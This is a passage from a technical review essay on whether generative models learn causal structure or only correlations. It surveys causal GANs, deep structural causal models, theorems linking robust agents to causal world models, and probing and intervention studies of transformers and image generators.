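The guarantee for the whole system also requires every combination of labels to occur in the training data, and CelebA has no women with mustaches. The theorem does not constrain what the generator draws for that combination, because there is no real distribution to match. The generator still drew women with mustaches, as long as training did not last very long.

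The graph explains only part of this result. It explains why the Controller put "female" and "mustache" together, but not how the image generator, which never received that pair of labels in training, could draw a plausible face for it. That ability came from the ordinary generalization of neural networks, and longer training could remove it.

### Changing one image instead of a population

CausalGAN can generate a population of faces with mustaches, but it can't take one photograph and show the same person with a mustache. The second task is a counterfactual, and its first step, abduction, is to infer the noise that produced that particular image. Pawlowski and colleagues designed their deep structural causal models to make this step practical.

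For single numbers such as age, they use normalizing flows, which are networks built only from reversible operations. Running one backwards from an observed value recovers the noise exactly. Reversible networks are costly for images, so an additional network estimates a compact summary of the image's noise. Whatever the model fails to predict, pixel by pixel, counts as the remaining noise. In the version they tested, the counterfactual comes down to simple arithmetic:

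new image = original image + (prediction with the new causes − prediction with the old causes)

Fine details that the model never predicted therefore carry over from the original.

The group tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were brighter. They set the brightness to 64 + 191 · σ(2t − 5 + 0.5ε), where t is thickness, ε is random noise and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A digit with thickness 2 and brightness 140 is unusually bright, since with zero noise its brightness would be about 115. Solving for the noise gives ε ≈ 1.2. If the thickness rises to 4 and the noise stays the same, the brightness becomes about 250. A model without the arrow from thickness to brightness would leave it at 140.

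The group tested three models on counterfactuals of this kind, raising thickness by 2. Because it had made the digits, it could calculate the correct images and measure the average error per pixel. The fit column gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, where higher is better.

| Model | Assumed arrows | Fit to data | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | −5,925 | 41.6 |
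| Conditional | Thickness → image, brightness → image | −5,527 | 31.8 |
| Full | The same, plus thickness → brightness | −5,693 | 17.6 |

The conditional model fits best overall, but its counterfactual error is almost twice that of the full model. Lower bounds allow only a rough comparison of fit, but a user who chose among these models by fit would have picked the wrong one for counterfactuals.

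The same method generated counterfactual brain scans from data in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. The assumed graph linked age, sex, total brain volume and the volume of the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities. Raising a person's age enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain slightly, while the individual pattern of folds stayed the same. These changes are plausible, but nobody can observe what the same brain would look like today if the person were older. Pawlowski's group suggests that a second scan some years later could serve as an approximate check. It also warns that careless users could claim to have discovered a causal structure that they had assumed.

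### Testing whether the data can answer the question

Both of these systems assume no hidden confounders, which is rarely safe outside an artificial dataset. The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues relax this assumption. The graph must still show which variables might share a hidden cause, and the networks for those variables receive some of the same noise. But if hidden causes are allowed, the data may no longer determine an effect, so the method checks whether they do before giving an estimate.

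The algorithm trains two models with the same graph. Both have to fit the data, but training also pushes one model's estimate of the effect as high as possible and the other's as low as possible. This pressure weakens over time, so fitting the data matters most by the end. The graph and the data together determine the effect if the two final estimates agree, but not if they still differ.

If the graph for the panel of two lights allows both a direct wire and a hidden switch, the two estimates of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) would ideally end at 0.4 and 0.9, the limits given earlier. If the graph allows only an arrow from X to Y, both would end at 0.8.

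An effect can sometimes be identified despite a hidden common cause. Suppose a hidden switch affects both X and Y, but X affects Y only through a third light, Z, which the switch doesn't affect directly. Then the effect of X on Z is unconfounded, and so is the effect of Z on Y among photographs in which X has the same value. Combining these two effects gives the effect of X on Y, even though nobody has observed the switch.

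This "front-door" graph was one of eight small graphs in Xia's experiments. The gap between the two models gradually shrank toward zero in the four cases where the effect was identifiable, and grew quickly and stayed wide in the other four. The group proves that the procedure would classify every case correctly given unlimited data and perfect training, but with real data, someone must decide how small a gap counts as agreement.

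An ordinary generator produces an output for any request, even when its training data are compatible with many different answers. It has no way to indicate that the data can't settle the question.

### Separating an object from its texture and background

In another design, the causal graph describes how a picture is put together and not what causes what in the world. The motivation is a familiar failure of image classifiers. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a network can learn to recognize cows by the grass. To break this association, Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, split an image generator into three mechanisms, for shape, texture and background. A fixed formula combines their outputs at each pixel:

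image = m · f + (1 − m) · b

Here m is a mask that is close to 1 where the object is and close to 0 elsewhere, f is the object's texture, and b is the background.

During training, all three mechanisms receive the same label and noise, and they learn to reproduce an image from BigGAN, an existing generator trained on ImageNet's collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Additional objectives keep the mechanisms separate. For example, one rewards the background network for images in which another network detects no prominent object, so the object gradually shrinks and disappears. After training, each mechanism can receive a different label. One resulting image has the shape of a mushroom, the texture of a barrel and a background from photographs of gray whales.

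Counterfactual images can teach a classifier to ignore misleading cues. In one experiment, the color of handwritten digits matched their identity in the training set but was random in the test set. A classifier trained on the original images got 35.9% of the test digits right. Adding images from an ordinary GAN raised this to only 40.7%, because the GAN reproduced the same misleading colors. With counterfactual images, it rose to 95.1%, but the researchers had to specify that shape was the cue that mattered. The gain was smaller on photographs, where classifiers lose accuracy when objects appear on random backgrounds instead of typical ones. Counterfactual images reduced that loss from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points.

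The separation made the images less realistic, and it depends on assumptions that fit only some images. Sauer and Geiger note that it breaks down in scenes with several objects and in medical images, which have no clear foreground. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) argues that the design doesn't extend to an unknown number of underlying factors, and that training a separate generator for each aspect of an image is computationally infeasible. Komanduri and colleagues also call the design computationally demanding.

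The complaint about computing requirements is only partly fair. Training took less than 12 hours on a single graphics card, but only because each mechanism started from BigGAN, which had needed up to 48 hours on 512 specialized processor cores. This reliance on BigGAN also matters to the question of whether causal structure must be designed in, because BigGAN had learned to draw objects and backgrounds without any causal design. The added structure separated abilities that ordinary training had already produced.

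### Do ordinary generators preserve causal effects?

If causal structure must be designed in, generators without it should lose causal information. *On the causality-preservation capabilities of generative modelling* (Bauwelinckx, Dhaene and colleagues, 2023) tests this on tables of numbers. Companies and researchers increasingly use generative models to produce artificial records they can share without exposing real people, and those who analyze the records often want to learn about causes.

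The group first wrote down a causal model with five variables. Two of them, z₁ and z₂, are pure noise. They determine x₁ and x₂, which in turn affect y, and y also depends on its own previous value:

- x₁ = z₁ + z₂ + noise
- x₂ = z₂ + noise
- y = 0.5 · (previous y) + x₁ + x₂ + noise

They generated 10,000 rows from this model, trained a GAN on them and drew 10,000 new rows from the GAN. Then they applied the same statistical method to both tables. Since the method recovered the right numbers from the original table, any error in its results from the second table had to come from the GAN.

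In the simplest case, ordinary regression estimated the three effects of z₁ and z₂ on x₁ and x₂ at 1.02 to 1.08, close to the true value of 1. The influence of the previous y inevitably disappeared, because an ordinary GAN generates rows in no particular order.

TimeGAN, a GAN designed for sequences, was a fairer test. Its results on the original data were poor and varied widely between runs. The group then changed the data so that z₁ and z₂ also carried over from one moment to the next. TimeGAN then reproduced the effects on x₁ and x₂ accurately but still failed to reproduce the influence of the previous y. It also roughly doubled the effects of x₁ and x₂ on y, to 2.07 and 2.00.

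The doubling arises because, when x₁ and x₂ change slowly, y settles near the value at which y = 0.5y + x₁ + x₂, which is 2x₁ + 2x₂. TimeGAN had apparently found this simpler rule, which gives similar values of y under these conditions without any memory. But if someone suddenly changed x₁, the rule would predict that the full effect on y arrives at once, when it actually builds up over several steps.

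In the hardest test, the group used an algorithm called LiNGAM to try to recover the whole causal graph from each table of data. LiNGAM relies on the fact, described earlier, that non-Gaussian noise can reveal the direction of a linear effect, so the group made the noise non-Gaussian for this test. They also left time out. They compared an ordinary GAN with a variant of CausalGAN that had the correct graph built in. The table shows some of the estimated effects for a representative run.

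| Effect | Original data | CausalGAN variant | Ordinary GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ → x₁ | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| z₂ → x₂ | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| x₁ → y | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| z₁ → z₂ | 0 | 0 | −1.11 |
| x₂ → x₁ | 0 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On the ordinary GAN's data, LiNGAM missed most of the real effects and reported large ones that did not exist. Its results also varied across repeated runs on the same table.

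The experiment can't show that the GAN learned correlations but not causes, because every method in it works only from the statistics of the table. A GAN that copied the distribution perfectly would have passed every test suited to its output format, whatever its internal structure. The GAN failed because it didn't accurately reproduce features of the data that causal analysis depends on. These failures matter to anyone who uses artificial records, but they provide little evidence about whether good prediction requires causal structure.

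Newer generators fit causal graphs better than older ones. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2026) compared 13 generators on 29 datasets, six of which had expert-validated causal graphs. A causal graph implies that certain variables become independent once others are known, and the benchmark checks whether the artificial data obey these rules. On a scale where real data score 1, the three diffusion models scored between 0.57 and 0.70, against 0.08 for CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables. The scores are normalized, so 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the rules held. The test also can't detect every reversed arrow, because graphs whose arrows point in different directions can imply the same rules.

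The diffusion models had no causal graph. Jiang and colleagues attribute the models' success to the training task, which requires them to reconstruct each variable from all the others. Two generators that try to learn the structure of the data scored only 0.35 and 0.14, so a generator that has to work out the structure for itself can do worse than one with no graph. Designing a graph into a generator helped in the earlier experiment, where the graph was correct.

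### What newer causal models still need

Recent work uses more capable image networks within the same causal framework. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns a smooth path from noise to images. Following this path backwards is a natural way to recover an image's noise. The images are far more detailed than handwritten digits, but the causal assumptions have not changed since 2020. The graph must have no loops, and each variable's noise must be independent of the others', which rules out hidden confounders.

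Earlier models needed a label for every relevant cause in every image. The model used in *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) can predict missing labels from the image itself, but someone still has to decide which labels to use and how causal arrows connect them.

The same is true when a generator writes text. *CasualSynth* (2026) draws values, such as a patient's age and diagnosis, from a causal model, then generates a document that expresses them, such as a clinical note. Its guarantees are relative to the assumed causal model. When the causal graph is learned from data instead of supplied by an expert, several graphs usually fit the data equally well. The system selects one of them, and the guarantees hold only if that choice was right.

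Causal foundation models seem to avoid the problem, since the user supplies only a dataset. Developers train them on many simulated worlds. For each one, a program draws a random causal graph, functions and noise, generates a dataset, and computes the true answers to counterfactual questions. The network learns to predict the answers from the datasets. *CAFE* (2026) follows this approach, as does *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026), whose model handles up to 35 variables.

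Here the assumptions lie in the choice of simulated worlds. For example, the simulator behind *CAFE* draws only graphs without loops, and *CAFE* reports that training on a narrower family of graphs can make predictions worse on others. No amount of simulation can distinguish worlds that produce identical data. Suppose a simulator drew each of the three wirings of the light panel equally often. Given the photographs, a network trained to minimize its squared error would estimate P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) as the average of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.6. That is the best estimate under the simulator's assumptions, but it is wrong for all three wirings.

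### If people supply the graph, what has the model learned?

An obvious objection to all of these systems is that people did the causal reasoning and the network only filled in the details, but their designers can reply that those details are substantial. An arrow from thickness to brightness doesn't show whether thicker digits are brighter or dimmer, or by how much, and an arrow from age to ventricle volume doesn't show what a ventricle looks like. The networks learned all of this from data. If the graph is right, what they learned is knowledge about effects, and a model can use it to predict the results of interventions that nobody has carried out.

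A second reply is that someone can hold a belief regardless of where it came from. A medical student who reads that smoking causes cancer also gets the causal link from someone else. Sauer and Geiger similarly see the assumed structure as a principled way to put expert knowledge into a machine.

These replies show that a generative model can represent causal structure and use it correctly. They don't show that the model learned the structure from training, since the Causal Controller fitted the labels equally well with every arrow in its causal graph reversed.

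Scale is a more serious difficulty. The brain model covers an image and four other variables, and CausalGAN covers a small set of facial labels. A general video generator has no fixed list of variables. In a street scene, a parked car may affect nothing until someone opens its door into the path of a cyclist. Nobody could draw a causal graph in advance for every scene a user might request, and general-purpose image and video generators train without one.

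These systems also don't show that causal structure must be designed in. They show that a built-in graph is enough for correct answers about interventions if the graph is right and the effect is identifiable. They don't rule out that a network trained only to predict could learn the right structure from data much richer than a table or a set of labeled faces.

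## The case that causal structure emerges from prediction

Researchers who expect causal structure to emerge from prediction are usually thinking of more varied data than labeled photographs of one population in which nobody has intervened.

Proponents of this view take the history of physics as their precedent. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very precisely. Isaac Newton later found laws that explained the ellipses and also applied to problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hope for foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The hope is that learning to predict sequences will lead a network to learn the mechanisms that produce them.

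### Why a mechanism can be the shortest explanation

Suppose a panel has five lights in a row. A coin toss sets the first, and each of the others copies the one before it, with occasional faults. Nine numbers describe the panel: the probability that the first light is on and, for each of the other four, the probability that it is on when the previous light is on and the probability that it is on when the previous light is off.

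Now suppose people tamper with the panel and the photographs show what they did. Each light may be left alone, forced on or forced off, which gives 3⁵ = 243 conditions. The correlations between the lights differ between conditions, so a list of correlations needs a separate table for each. The causal model can use the same nine numbers throughout, because forcing a light on or off replaces that light's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged.

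A model with the arrows reversed also needs only nine numbers for the untouched panel, but once people start forcing lights, it needs extra rules to correct its wrong predictions. A network has limited capacity and sees only some of the 243 conditions in training, so the causal model has the advantage of taking up less room and giving correct predictions for conditions the network has never seen.

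This argument depends on the variety of the data. If all the photographs show the untouched panel, the reversed model is just as short as the true one, so preferring short explanations doesn't help choose between them.

### What training data record

Text and video contain much more of this variety than a collection of faces does. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Experimental results are still experimental when someone else reads about them. Language models train on scientific articles and on programmers' reports of what happened when they changed a line of code.

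Fiction also describes interventions. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) quotes a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which Alice reasons about what she could do if a cake made her larger or smaller, then eats it and grows. Knowing what eating the cake does helps in predicting the next words of such a passage.

*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lists other cues people use. Causes come before their effects, most everyday events have only one or a few important causes, and people explain causes to one another. Some of these cues are also available to a network that learns from video or text. None is fully reliable. For example, a barometer falls before a storm but doesn't cause it.

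Lange and Kording nevertheless agree with Pearl that more data of the same kind is not enough. A learner also needs either knowledge of the subject or a different kind of data, such as the results of an intervention. A large body of text may contain both.

### Coping with change requires a causal model

The argument so far makes it plausible that a good predictor would represent causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a certain kind of success is impossible without it. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff. Predicting a label counts as a decision, with accuracy as the payoff. The proof makes four main assumptions:

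- The payoff depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, in a way that is known.
- The decision does not affect those variables, just as a weather forecast does not affect the weather.
- No single decision is best in every environment.
- The agent knows how the environment has changed and chooses the best decision after every "local" intervention, which sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others. It also does so when chance determines which of several interventions takes place.

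Given these assumptions, the agent's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff. The result holds for all environments except a set of measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the example of the panel with two lights, suppose an agent bets on whether Y is on without seeing the panel. A correct bet that Y is on pays $3, and a correct bet that Y is off pays $2. If p is the probability that Y is on, the two bets are equally good when 3p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4. The best bet is "on" above that value and "off" below it.

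An experimenter now tells the agent that someone will either force X on and leave Y alone, with probability q, or force Y off. The probability that Y is on is therefore q · P(Y=1 | do(X=1)).

If X controls Y, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8, and a perfect agent switches from "off" to "on" at q = 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Under the other two wirings, that probability is 0.5, and the agent switches at q = 0.8. By varying q and watching the bets, the experimenter can work out how forcing X on affects Y without looking at the lights. Repeating the procedure with X forced off shows whether X affects Y. If the payoff also depended on X, similar bets would show whether Y affects X.

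A second theorem covers agents that are good but not optimal. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small shortfalls in payoff, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the shortfall. For example, an agent that switched at q = 0.52 instead of 0.5 would lead the experimenter to estimate the effect as 0.77 instead of 0.8. The reconstructed model may also lack weak causal arrows. In a third theorem, they prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

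Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the diseases, symptoms and side effects influence one another.

The theorem shows that if an agent makes good decisions after every possible intervention on its environment, its decisions about a single payoff are enough to recover the causal relations among all the variables that affect that payoff, including ones the agent never observes. This assumption is very demanding. No real system has been shown to meet it, and Richens and Everitt expect that only part of the causal model can be recovered from agents that cope with fewer changes.

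They also expected that the second assumption, that decisions do not affect the environment, could be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that the decision affects the environment.

### Pursuing many goals requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that act over many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current one. Each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. Its success rate on every goal must be at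 least a certain fraction of the best possible rate.

The theorem is that the probability of each outcome of each action can be calculated from the agent's choices, within some margin of error. These probabilities are a world model, since they are enough to simulate the environment.

The proof again relies on finding the point where an agent's choice switches. Suppose that a robot's push knocks a cup over with probability 0.3, and the robot must choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, knocking the cup over at most r times or more than r times. Its first action reveals its choice. When r is small, a capable robot picks "more than r". It switches to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of successes, which is 30. An observer who sees the switch at 30 can infer that the probability is about 0.3.

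If P is the true probability, n is the largest number of subgoals in a goal, and δ is the fraction by which the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the probability P is 0.3, an agent that reaches half the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 subgoals determines P to within about 0.09. With 10,001 subgoals, the margin falls to about 0.009. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate world model if it can pursue goals with enough subgoals.

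By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the probabilities. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The group also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

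This world model contains some causal information, because it predicts the results of actions, but it doesn't have to contain the causal relations between variables that change at the same moment. If pressing a button changes both lights on a panel at once, an agent can learn exactly how often each combination of lights follows without knowing which light controls the other. It would need to know that only if somebody rewired the panel or set one of the lights directly. An agent therefore needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in the same environment.

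Richens and colleagues left open whether their result holds when an agent can't see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents and to those that choose their actions partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives similar requirements for decisions under uncertainty.

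### Why the theorems do not cover an ordinary GAN

Neither theorem applies directly to a GAN trained on one fixed set of photographs. The second is about agents that act to pursue goals, which a GAN does not do. The first is closer, since Richens and Everitt count some generative tasks as decisions. But it applies only to systems that perform well after the environment changes. GAN training rewards only a match with one unchanging distribution, so a GAN can reach the best possible score without meeting that condition.

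The theorem also doesn't show that training produces a causal model. Richens and Everitt write that if an agent's training data do not identify the causal model, the agent can neither learn it nor cope with the changes. Photographs of the untouched panel don't identify the wiring, so no training method can guarantee good bets from them without further assumptions. Pearl makes the same point, although this theorem is the one most often cited for the third position.

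There is reason to expect training on many environments to produce causal models, because a network that has to perform well under a wide range of known changes can't do so with correlations from only one environment. Whether the text or video used to train current models covers enough changes is an empirical question, and researchers have approached it with small artificial worlds whose true causes they know.

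### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to find causes by watching someone else do experiments. Their artificial world has five variables, A to E. At the start of each episode, a program draws a new causal graph, including the strength of each effect. The agent has enough steps to set every variable once and see what happens to the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and must choose which variable to set and to what value.

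The agent learned from records of an expert program, without taking any actions itself during training. The expert experimented on each variable in turn, worked out the causal graph and took the best action. The agent's only training objective was to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

The training records omitted one kind of causal relation. In the training episodes, D never affected E, directly or through other variables, although a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test episodes, D strongly affected E, and in the hardest version, setting D was the best way to raise E. A network that had only memorized which variables affected which during training would have failed.

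The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen's group then checked whether it could have used a simpler method. One repeats whatever action produced the highest value of the target during the experiments. Another finds the action that changed the target most, and reverses it if the change was downward. Two more rely on correlations among the observed values. The agent's choices matched the best strategy much more often than they matched any of these four.

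A second experiment had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and a signal showed which five. The expert experimented only on those. When the agent received combinations of variables that had never appeared together in training, it soon learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and ignore the others.

The group also used a more complicated world in which the agent sees an image of several objects and gets a reward for picking up the odd one out. A hidden rule determines whether color, shape or texture counts, and the agent can test each possibility by changing an object's features with a "magic wand". Here the network learned much better when it also had to predict explanations in words, such as a statement that shape mattered.

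Explanations even helped networks resolve perfect confounding. In one set of training records, the rewarded object was unique in color, shape and texture, so the rewards couldn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl considers necessary.

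Finally, they gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples. One of the three features was correct in some of them, and another was correct in the rest. Chinchilla could then experiment and find the right answer when the third feature was correct, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

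These results contradict the claim that passive training can teach only associations, but they depended heavily on the training records, which contained well-designed experiments followed by the best possible actions. The agent learned a method for finding causes, and the group's follow-up tests showed that it had to apply this method by intervening at test time, because watching was not enough. The worlds were also small, and the agent had exactly as many inputs and actions as variables. An ordinary image generator has no experiments to imitate and no way to carry out its own.

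### A network that learned causal models from text

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether a network can learn causal models and reason about counterfactuals by predicting text, without acting. They invented a simple language for describing structural causal models with four variables, V1 to V4. Each variable is the sum of a constant, noise and the effects of the variables before it. The four constants and six effect weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible models.

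Each causal model has an arbitrary four-letter code, and the training text contains two kinds of strings about it. Data strings give the code, up to two interventions, and one noisy set of resulting values. Inference strings give the code, one or two observations, and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answer for each variable.

The answers come from the same three-step calculation as in the mustache example. For example, if V2 equals V1 plus 1 plus noise, and the observed values are 0.2 for V1 and 1.5 for V2, then the noise was 0.3. With the same noise, V2 would have been 3.3 if V1 had been 2.

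For 1,000 randomly chosen models, the training data contained only data strings. To answer a counterfactual question about one of these models, the network had to infer that model's weights from noisy results and apply a method of reasoning that appeared in training only with other models.

The network was a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict the next token. Its counterfactual estimates were off by an average of 0.016 for the 1,000 withheld models and 0.017 for the others. Always giving the overall average would have led to errors of 2.2 to 2.3. The network can't have memorized the answers for the withheld models, because those answers never appeared in its training text.

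Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the causal models inside the network. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, after it had processed a four-letter code. They trained linear decoders to predict each of the ten weights from these activations, and tested the decoders on 1,000 causal models that were not used to train them. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In the seventh layer, accuracy ranged from 45% for the effect of V1 on V4 to 100% for the constant in V1.

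A decoder can find information that the network never uses, so they also edited the activations. In the reported example, they adjusted the third layer until the decoder indicated that V1 affected V2, which was not true of the original model. The network's answers changed to those that would be correct if V1 did affect V2. This is strong evidence that the network computed its answers from an internal causal model, at least in that case.

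However, the decoders recovered most weights far less accurately than the network's nearly perfect answers would suggest. The network may store some of the information elsewhere, or in a form that linear decoders can't read.

The task also left out some of the hardest parts of learning causes. Effects always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so the network only had to learn whether one variable affected another and whether the effect was positive or negative, not which was the cause. The task had no hidden confounders, and the text clearly marked every intervention. Butkus and Kriegeskorte call this a toy setting, but the result is enough to refute the claim that training on prediction can never produce causal reasoning. It is still unclear how much of this happens in a model trained on ordinary text, where people describe interventions vaguely and sometimes wrongly.

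### Are language models repeating causal facts?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal information but draw the opposite conclusion. Their example is that temperature falls with altitude. One can learn this by collecting measurements from many places and inferring the causal relation, or by reading it on Wikipedia. A language model trained on the article can answer correctly by reproducing an association between words, without having inferred anything about altitude or temperature.

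Zečević and colleagues describe a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem. Under the theorem, drawing causal conclusions from observational data requires causal assumptions, but text can state those assumptions and also be part of the data. In formal terms, one causal model describes the world, and a second generates text, with facts about the first as its variables. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training data and repeating it is the best way to reduce the training error. This would explain why such models are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since texts also contain false causal claims.

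The researchers admit that their conjecture is almost impossible to prove, because they would have to trace each answer to its source in the training text, so they tested how well models answered causal questions instead. In one set, the models had to say, for example, whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 answered 45% of these questions correctly, and 100% after the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. GPT-4 got all of them right without examples, though the researchers suspected that the questions were in its training data.

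These models are long out of date, so their scores matter less than what the questions can show. In one variation, the causes had invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered all six of these questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered none correctly. GPT-4 could not have learned what a Quab causes from its training text, so it must have applied a general pattern of reasoning to the facts in the question. That goes beyond repeating causal facts, although the pattern itself may well have come from text.

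The two experiments with artificial worlds challenge the conjecture more directly, because in both a network gave correct causal answers that were not in its training data. The agent that used D to raise E had never seen an episode in which D affected E, and the transformer had never seen a counterfactual answer for the withheld models. These results don't disprove the conjecture, which was stated for large language models, but they show that training on prediction need not lead to parroting.

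A weaker version of the parrot argument still holds, because in each of these successes somebody had put interventions or causal explanations into the data. The networks combined and extended that information but did not extract it from observations alone. Zečević and colleagues add that "understanding" arguably means learning from measurements, which reading an article does not involve. By that standard, the medical student who reads that smoking causes cancer would not understand it either.

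### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues used planetary motion, the problem Kepler and Newton worked on, to test whether learning to predict can lead to learning the underlying mechanism. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million of these sequences to predict the next position.

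The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen before. The question was whether it made these predictions using anything like Newton's mechanics.

To find out, the group trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the forces on planets. Someone who already knows Newton's laws should need only a few examples to do this, since the laws state that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The group gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

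They next trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula was nonsense and changed with each sample of solar systems. For one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

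Part of this failure may come from the data. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so little about it can be inferred from a record of positions. Unlike the transformer, the comparison model had the masses. But the missing masses don't explain why the transformer's formulas also got the effect of distance wrong, and in a different way for each sample.

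The result fits the compression argument better than it first appears to. The simulated planets did not affect one another and nothing else disturbed their orbits, so ellipses were enough to predict their motion, and Newton's law would not have improved the predictions. The law would be useful for predicting tides or the effect of a second star passing by, but the training data included neither. A network trained on more varied motion might learn something closer to the law, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

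Designing the structure into the model also has support. Vafa's group notes that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello may learn which moves are legal without learning the exact board. Vafa's group trained several types of network on 20 million games, recorded only as lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained the networks further to reconstruct the board from the moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but even the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. A network that only has to predict the next move gains little from distinguishing between boards that allow the same moves.

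Vafa's finding is compatible with an earlier one on the same game that seems to contradict it, because the two concern different abilities. As Richens and Everitt describe it, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that a network trained on Othello moves contained a representation of the board. When they edited that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board. Li's group tested whether a network uses the board to predict moves, while Vafa's tested whether it relies on the board when it learns a new task.

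## What has been found inside trained image generators

Editing an Othello network's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Researchers have run similar experiments on image generators to test whether a network trained only on pictures has separate parts for the things in a scene, such as trees, hair and lamps. The middle layers are the natural place to look because a GAN's latent variables are independent random numbers, so anything that corresponds to a tree must form between them and the pixels.

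### Finding the units that draw trees

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined GANs that were each trained on photographs of one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms. Each layer of these generators outputs a stack of coarse grids of numbers, one grid per "unit", and each number shows how active the unit is at that place in the picture. The layer they studied most has 512 units.

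To match units to objects, the group used a separate network that marks which pixels show objects such as trees, doors and sofas. They enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the image, kept the region where the unit was most active, and compared it with the marked pixels. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a table and an active region are the same size and half of each lies inside the other, the score is 1/3.

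One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables. The tables differed in color, material and viewpoint, so the unit was responding to more than a patch of brown. In a living-room generator with 14 such layers, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and the units in layers 10 onward mostly matched materials, edges and colors.

Many units had no such clear meaning. When people described what activated each of the 512 units in one layer, at least half agreed on a word for only 201. The automatic method confidently labeled 154 of those, and raters judged 149 of the labels accurate.

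A unit that is active wherever there are trees might still play no part in drawing them. Bau's group therefore intervened. They switched a set of units off by setting their values to zero, and switched them on by setting them to the average values they take where the object is present. The average causal effect of a set of units U on an object class c is

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(image with U on)] − E[s_c(image with U off)]

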